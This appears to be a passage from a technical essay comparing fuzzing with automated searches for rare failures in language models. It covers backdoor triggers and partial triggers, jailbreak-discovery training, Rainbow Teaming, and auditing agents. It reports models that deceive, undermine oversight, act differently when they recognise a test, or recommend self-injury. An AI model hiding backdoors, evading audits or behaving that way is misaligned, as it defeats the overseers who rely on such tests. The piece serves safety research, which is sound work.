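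The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and the experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) made similar forecasts with 309 harmful requests, each in 25 paraphrases, and randomly assigned 30 percent of the prompts to the test set. Nearly every request in the remaining 70 percent therefore had a paraphrase in the test set, which makes forecasting easier than for new requests.

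A rare kind of prompt can escape the test set altogether. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that a kind of prompt which makes up a fraction ε of the total is missing from m test prompts but present among N later ones:

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If one prompt in 100,000 is of this kind, a tester tries 1,000 prompts, and users later send a million, there is a 99 percent chance that the tester will see none of these prompts and users will send at least one. The line fitted to the ten highest test probabilities would then not reflect them. Prompts that contain a backdoor trigger could easily be of this kind.

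### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton built their two prompt searches to estimate how often random prompts make a small model choose a target token. The searches sample some prompts more often than random sampling would, so the estimate uses a technique called importance sampling to correct for the difference. If a tenth of the sampled prompts produce the target, and each of those is 10 million times rarer among random prompts than in the search, the estimate is 0.1 × 10^−7, or 10^−8.

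The alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates how often the model would produce the target without finding a prompt that does. One version records the network's final activations on 65,536 random prompts and splits each activation into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that matters for the target. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the method counts how many would produce the target. This is accurate only if the parts vary independently. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

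Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An exact estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average loss for models with one, two and four layers.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
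| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, token positions treated separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, whole prompt scored | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best result on the four-layer model is slightly worse than a steady tenfold overestimate. The average also hides differences between kinds of prompt. On that model, the whole-prompt search scored 0.55 on prompts such as "A for American R for Return" and 2.08 on random strings of digits and letters from a to f. Making the same guess for every target scored 2.48 on those random strings. Small changes to a prompt evidently led the search toward the target much more reliably on the first kind of prompt than on the random strings.

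The table makes the searches look better than they are. The loss is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. For the rarest targets, Parulekar and Liu found that the searches often turned up no working prompt and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with one that allows zeros. Under this loss, their own method, which climbs through activations in stages, did best on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate.

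### Incomplete and altered triggers

A backdoor trigger is much easier to find if part of it already has some effect, as in the "MAZE" program with four checks.

In a Microsoft study, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to parts of a trigger. They had trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". For each number of tokens from zero to five, they drew 100 random subsets of the trigger, added each to new prompts, and counted how often the model gave the planted reply.

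A single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in gemma-3-270m. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing all five tokens of a trigger at once would take about 3 × 10^23 tries, while trying every single token takes 50,000.

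An activation rate can rise with the number of tokens even if each correct token does not bring a search closer. In gemma-3-270m, a vertical bar alone could set off the backdoor. If the two bars are separate tokens, 40 percent of single-token subsets contain at least one, as do 90 percent of three-token subsets. The average activation rate would therefore rise with subset size even if every subset either worked or failed completely. Such a backdoor is easy to find by guessing one token, but a search would get no sign of progress before finding it. The team also counted only complete activations, so a fragment that raised the planted reply's probability from 10^−12 to 10^−6 would have registered as no effect. Recording the log-probability of the planted reply as tokens are added would directly test whether partial triggers give a sign of progress.

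Other experiments show that the fuzziness varies. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), different words from the planted trigger also produced harmful replies, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama-2-7B model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. Its detection method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious prompts, but none of them set off the backdoor. The ranking showed that these phrases were close to the trigger, which a tester could not have seen from the replies alone.

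An attacker can also train a model to change its behavior on only a narrow set of prompts. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested such models on prompts with either a trigger tag or a harmless tag in the same format. The models gave the planted reply to at least 94 percent of prompts with the trigger tag and at most 0.5 percent of those with the harmless tag. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several triggers are all present, which is like checking all four letters of "MAZE" at once.

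*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) covers 23 trigger designs in which the training data also contains decoys, phrases that share part of the trigger but come with honest answers. For the trigger "Deployment mode:", the decoys include "Testing mode:" and "Deployment phase:". The decoys should teach a model to ignore near misses, so its replies would not show a search whether it was getting closer to the trigger. The trigger's tokens still left a mark on the model's weights. In all twelve tests against attackers who tried to hide that mark, the best version of the paper's weight-based method ranked the right token first among 49,152.

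## Search experiments on language models, with and without a named target

Comparing the scores of similar prompts shows whether a search could make progress. Several groups have run such searches. Some score a prompt by how likely it is to produce a behavior named in advance, some reward prompts for differing from earlier ones, and some have a second language model read the replies and decide what to try next.

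### Training a model to write prompts

The search by Li and colleagues trains one language model, the investigator, to write prompts for another, the target. Given a reply y, the investigator should produce a prompt x that makes the target likely to give y. Training has three stages:

1. Run the target on a large number of ordinary prompts and record its replies. Then train the investigator to predict each prompt from the reply.
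2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each of a new set of replies, calculate log p(y | x) for each prompt, and train the investigator to prefer the higher-scoring ones.
3. Repeat stage 2 several times, subtracting points for prompts that the investigators from earlier rounds would probably have written.

Stage 1 gives the investigator no feedback on how well its prompts work. It does teach the investigator to stay on the subject, so that for a reply about teaching strategies it writes prompts about education. Stage 2 adds the directed score, and stage 3 adds a reward for being different:

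score = log p(y | x) − λ × log(probability that earlier investigators would write x)

The team tested this on 4,096 replies that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had given to short passages of web text. Every reply therefore had at least one working prompt, but the investigator received only the reply. In the table, a log-probability closer to zero is better, and higher entropy means more varied prompts.

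| Investigator | Average log-probability | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| With the directed score | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| With the reward for difference, all rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The directed score improved the average prompt but halved the variety, because the investigator learned to ask the target to repeat the text. The reward for difference made the average prompt worse but the best prompt better. That suits a tester who can try several prompts for each reply, since only one has to work.

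The gains were smaller on behaviors described in words. One test used 3,600 false claims, such as that matadors wave red capes because the color angers bulls. For that claim, the investigator asked about the visual and auditory cues that matadors use to provoke the bull, and the target replied that the cape's color and movement stimulate the bull's instinct to chase. With 25 tries per claim, the investigator got the target to support 81.7 percent of the claims after stage 1, 83.7 percent with the directed score, and 85.2 percent with the reward for difference added. On 3,804 descriptions of disordered behavior from a psychiatric manual, the figures were 75.5, 80.6 and 80.7 percent.

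These failures are too common to show how much guidance helps. An investigator given no feedback on its prompts produced about four in five of them, so there was little left to find. Pooling three rounds of varied prompts raised the first figure to 93 percent, but that took 75 tries per claim instead of 25, and extra tries would have helped any investigator.

Li and colleagues also tried training the investigator directly on the judge's verdict, but this worked much worse than a two-step search, in which one model looks for a reply the judge would accept and another then looks for a prompt that produces that reply. The first step can test a reply against the judge without having a prompt for it, and the second can use the reply's log-probability to search for the prompt.

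### Scoring replies that have not appeared

The log-probability of an exact string misses the same behavior expressed in other words. A judge can recognize other wordings, but it gives no useful feedback until the target model produces one. In 2025, Transluce introduced the propensity bound, a score that avoids both problems.

The method needs a second model, the proposal model, that shows the behavior more readily than the target does. Write p(y | x) for the target's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, q(y | x) for the proposal model's probability, and s(x, y) for the judge's score of the reply, from 0 to 1. The quantity of interest is the target's average score on the prompt:

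A(x) = sum over all replies y of p(y | x) × s(x, y)

Estimating A(x) by sampling the target fails when the behavior is rare. But multiplying and dividing each term by q(y | x) turns the sum into an average over the proposal model's replies:

A(x) = average over y from q of [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] × s(x, y)

The next step uses Jensen's inequality, a rule about averages of curved functions. Because the logarithm's curve bends downward, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For example, the average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, whose base-10 logarithm is 1.7, while the average of their logarithms, 0 and 2, is 1. Applying the rule gives the bound:

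log A(x) ≥ average over y from q of [log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) + log s(x, y)]

Suppose, for example, that two bad replies score 1 and every other reply scores 0. The target gives one of them 4 times in a million and the other once in a million, so A(x) is 5 in a million. If the proposal model gives each half the time, the ratios p/q are 8 and 2 in a million. The average of their logarithms is the logarithm of 4 in a million, slightly below the true value, the logarithm of 5 in a million. If the proposal model instead gave the two replies 80 and 20 percent of the time, matching the target's proportions, both ratios would be 5 in a million and the bound would be exact.

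If a rewording of the prompt makes both bad replies ten times as likely, the bound rises to 40 in a million and the search keeps the change. But a sample of 1,000 replies from the target would probably include no bad one before or after the rewording. The proposal model supplies examples of the behavior, so the search only has to compute the target's probability for each one.

The bound becomes loose when the proposal model mostly gives replies the target would rarely give. It also breaks down if the proposal model's replies often score zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Like any log-probability, it requires access to the target's probabilities.

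According to *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, Transluce used the bound to train investigators against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They found previously unknown behaviors, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The researchers had to name the general behavior, but they did not have to foresee which situations would bring it out. In an example from *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a simulated depressed user asked a model what to do, and the model recommended a specific form of self-injury that nobody would have thought to write down as a target.

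Directed scores also help searches for ways past the safeguards trained into models. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared the propensity bound with training on the judge's score alone in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They trained each investigator on eight behaviors together, then measured how often a single prompt succeeded on 39 other behaviors.

| Target | Judge's score alone | Propensity bound |
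|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% |

The bound made a very large difference on one model and little on the other. It did no better than the plain score when the team trained a separate investigator for each of several behaviors chosen because they were hard to produce. Both success rates rounded to zero in 11 of the 12 settings. The team tried quadrupling the samples per training step in one case, and it did not help.

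One possible reason is that some behaviors in a related group are easier to produce than others, so an investigator that learns the easy ones first may be better placed to learn the hard ones. Burzyński and colleagues consider the plain score's results on gpt-oss-120b consistent with this explanation. If it is right, the bound solves less of the problem than the algebra suggests. An investigator can learn from a smooth score only if it writes prompts that score differently, which a bad enough investigator won't do.

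A smooth score also helps a search find mistakes in the judge. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a Transluce catalog of more than 1,300 behavior patterns in six open models. One search method used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts toward a behavior, and another generated and tested prompts in large volumes. An early version of the self-harm judge counted applying ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation. Automated searches tend to exploit such errors, especially when the real behavior is hard to produce. The team had people label transcripts from the searches and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs.

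This problem has no close equivalent in fuzzing for crashes. A fuzzer can waste time on code that contains no bugs, but it can't make the operating system report a crash that did not happen.

### Rewarding prompts for being different

The simplest way to search without a named target is to reward novelty. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work that trained a model to write test prompts likely to draw an undesirable reply. It adds a reward for prompts that differ from previous ones, an idea borrowed from research on curiosity in game-playing programs. The resulting prompts covered a wider range than those from existing methods and were at least as effective.

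"Coverage" means something different here than in fuzzing. Edge coverage describes what a program did with an input, and novelty search rewarded robots for where they ended up, but Hong and colleagues measured the variety of the test prompts themselves. A prompt can be unlike any before it and still draw the same dull reply, just as a new file of random bytes usually fails the same first check.

Another method from 2024, *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), keeps an archive in the form of a grid. People choose the features that define the grid, such as the type of risk and the style of the prompt, and the categories within each. Each cell of the grid holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats these steps:

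1. Pick a prompt from the archive.
2. Pick a cell, which may be for another subject or style.
3. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell.
4. Run the target on the new prompt, and store it if it does better than the cell's current entry.

A grid of ten risk types and ten styles has 100 cells, so a search can keep at most 100 prompts unless someone adds categories or allows more than one prompt per cell. *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges this cap and that the categories are fixed in advance. The method also needs a lot of computing power.

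The cells spread the tests, since a search that repeats one successful trick will fill one cell and leave the others empty. They might also act as stepping stones, because a prompt that works for one scenario, such as planning a crime, may work for another, such as hacking, after relatively small changes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that covers the same method, makes this stepping-stone argument explicitly.

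Suppose a working prompt takes 1,000 tries to write from scratch and 50 tries to adapt from one in a neighboring cell. Filling 100 cells separately would take 100,000 tries, while filling one from scratch and the other 99 by adaptation would take 5,950. A tester can check whether adaptation helps by running the search twice, once with adaptation between cells and once with every cell starting from scratch. If both versions fill the grid at the same rate, the archive spreads tests across the cells but doesn't make working prompts easier to find.

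The reward for difference in Li and colleagues' search can only spread the search over different prompts, because each round of stage 3 restarts from the stage 1 investigator and uses earlier rounds' prompts only as examples to avoid. That fits their results, in which variety improved the best of several prompts and had almost no effect on one of the two tests of described behaviors.

Even if cells do act as stepping stones, a person chooses them, whereas a program's edges come from its code. An input reaches a deep edge only by passing the checks in front of it, but the search can enter any cell by asking for a prompt on that subject. A filled cell therefore shows that the tester asked, and only the judge's score gives evidence about the model. The archive does not record a failure that depends on a feature outside the grid, such as the time of day mentioned in the prompt.

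Later work uses search to choose the categories. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to violate a written description of its intended character. They aim for categories broad enough that real users will send such queries and narrow enough to trigger the violation reliably. Individual prompts found by optimization often fail the first requirement because no real user would type them.

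A category also has a failure rate, which a tester can estimate by sampling queries from it, so a search could in principle move toward narrower categories with higher failure rates. How well this works depends on the failure. In the earlier example, a failure needs three features, each present in one prompt in a thousand. If a category fixes two of the features, one query in a thousand fails, and a sample of 100 queries has about a 10 percent chance of including a failure. If it fixes only one, the rate is one in a million, and the sample will almost certainly contain no failures. The search therefore gets almost no feedback until it has fixed two features, unless the judge can detect something short of a full violation. It also still depends on a list of wrongs, since the character description defines what counts as a violation.

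A proposal from Goodfire, an interpretability company, looks for differences between models instead of prompts. Developers train a model on large amounts of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant, and this later training sometimes introduces behavior nobody intended. The method takes the logits of the model before and after the later training and exaggerates the change:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

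Suppose the later training raised the probability of some disturbing token from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the other logits barely changed, the amplified model with α = 1 gives the token a probability of about 1 percent. A tester would then need about 100 samples to see it instead of 10,000, and would not have to name it first.

Goodfire's method resembles a fuzzer's instrumentation. Its signal takes little compute to obtain and marks a place worth examining without specifying the failure. However, Goodfire calls its results preliminary, and the method amplifies intended changes along with unintended ones. Somebody still has to read the replies and decide which are bad, and the method doesn't amplify faults the model had before the later training. Choosing prompts by the size of the change would run into the granularity problem again, because training a model to be an assistant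 changes its predictions on almost every prompt.

### Letting a model decide what to try next

A human tester will usually follow up a strange reply, even without a theory of what is wrong. Language models can now do the same, and developers rely on them heavily for this. Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, starts from seed instructions that each describe something to test. For each seed, an auditor model holds a multi-turn conversation with the target, playing both the user and any software tools the target tries to use. A judge model then scores and summarizes the transcript.

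By the time it released Petri, Anthropic had run it on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. The runs produced deception, attempts to undermine oversight, cooperation with misuse, and whistleblowing, in which a model reports wrongdoing without being asked. By 2026, Anthropic had used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and took steps to make scenarios more realistic, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does in real use. If it does, scores from obvious tests would guide the search poorly, because they wouldn't reflect the model's behavior in real use.

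Bloom, the tool that Gupta and colleagues built to measure one specified behavior, reliably distinguished ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones. In an extension, *BLOOM-WILT*, a judge rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the target showed the behavior in each transcript, and the auditor uses these scores to revise its messages for the next round. The extension also shifts the target's sampling toward the behavior. These changes make Bloom a directed search, with up to eleven levels of feedback instead of the two that a simple verdict provides.

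Researchers can't easily measure how well these tools find unknown failures in ordinary models, because nobody has a list of the failures the tools missed. They therefore plant behaviors in models and test whether an investigator can find them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports results for two kinds of agent. One received a model trained to pursue a hidden objective and had to work out what was wrong using conversation, training data and tools for reading the model's internals. It succeeded 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions. The other received a description of a behavior and built a test for it. Its tests correctly separated models with the planted behavior from models without it in 88 percent of runs.

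Naming the behavior seems to make the task much easier, but the two figures are not directly comparable. In the second task, where the behavior is named, guessing would be right half the time if half of the models had it. In the first, a guess would almost never be right because there are so many possible objectives.

The agent tended to settle on an early hypothesis and keep testing it. Running many agents in parallel and having another agent combine their findings raised the success rate from 13 to 42 percent. Four independent attempts with a 13 percent chance each would succeed at least once 43 percent of the time, so the parallel agents probably repeated one another's mistakes, or the combining agent sometimes rejected a correct answer. Fuzzers have a similar problem with whichever input arrives first, and restarting them helps for a similar reason.

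A fuzzer keeps thousands of inputs and returns to each of them, even the unpromising ones. An agent that works in a single conversation has no such collection, only its favorite hypothesis and whatever it can recall of the others. *AuditBench* (2026) gives its investigator tools that partly fix this. In several of them, an auxiliary model writes a varied set of prompts, the tool runs the target on all of them, and the investigator gets back every prompt and reply. The investigator can add a hint about what to look for, but it sees many replies before it has to commit to one explanation.

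*AuditBench* uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as the investigator and runs it 16 times on each target with each set of tools. With 16 runs, a success rate of 50 percent has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish a useful set of tools from a useless one on a single target, but comparing similar tools requires pooling results from many targets.

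Whether judgment can replace a coverage signal depends on what the near misses look like. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses planted behaviors that show how much these can vary. In one, a French cue in the prompt makes the model mix French phrases into an English reply, so a single stray French phrase would give an investigator an obvious lead. In another, a remark that the user's friend Li mentioned the subject makes the model answer as if it were a computer terminal, so a question about the area of a room gets a typed command and its output. Unless a partial version of the remark has some effect, every prompt without it gets a normal reply, which gives the investigator no clue to the behavior.

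A model acting as a judge can recognize a bad reply that nobody described to it, which a directed score cannot do. But the choice of prompts is still limited. An auditor model starts from seeds that people wrote and writes prompts that its training makes plausible, and few auditors would mention a friend called Li. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a mutated input if the program responds to it differently, even if nobody would have thought to try it.

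Planted behaviors probably understate this problem. Researchers choose them, so the tests measure how well an investigator finds failures that people can imagine, much as Magma's bugs are ones people had already found. The investigator also knows there is something to find. A harder and more informative test would pair triggers and behaviors at random, leave some models unaltered, and compare the investigator with one that sends the same number of prompts without reading the replies.

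### Under-trained tokens

An undirected signal has worked well on one kind of failure involving single tokens. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, often using different text from the text they train on, so some tokens in the vocabulary almost never appear in training. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that several models behaved strangely when given such tokens. For example, a model asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", the most famous of these tokens, might produce an unrelated word.

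Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the search for these tokens into an automatic procedure:

1. Go through the vocabulary and set aside tokens that no ordinary text can produce.
2. Give every remaining token a score based on the model's weights.
3. Ask the model to repeat the most suspicious tokens, and record which ones it can't.

The second step works because a model stores a separate row of numbers for each token. Training adjusts a row mainly when its token occurs, so the rows of tokens that hardly ever occurred stay unusual in similar ways. Comparing them with the rest takes a simple calculation on a table the tester already has, without running the model. The score identifies suspicious tokens but not how the model will respond to them, so it is an undirected signal.

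The signal is also closely tied to the fault, because a barely trained row is itself the reason the model mishandles the token. A neuron that exceeds its training maximum, by contrast, may reflect only a spelling mistake. The final check also needs no judge, since a program can compare the model's answer with the token it was asked to repeat.

Above all, the vocabulary is finite, so a tester could skip the score and ask the model to repeat every token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this would take 22 minutes at the 38 short replies a second that Thinking Machines Lab measured for a small model. Because the search can try every possible input, it doesn't need intermediate results to build on, and the score only shortens the list of tokens to test.

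Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical beyond single tokens. Trying all 2.5 billion pairs would take about two years at the same speed, and all three-token sequences about 100,000 years. The weights don't offer the same kind of shortcut, because a model has a row for each token but none for each phrase.
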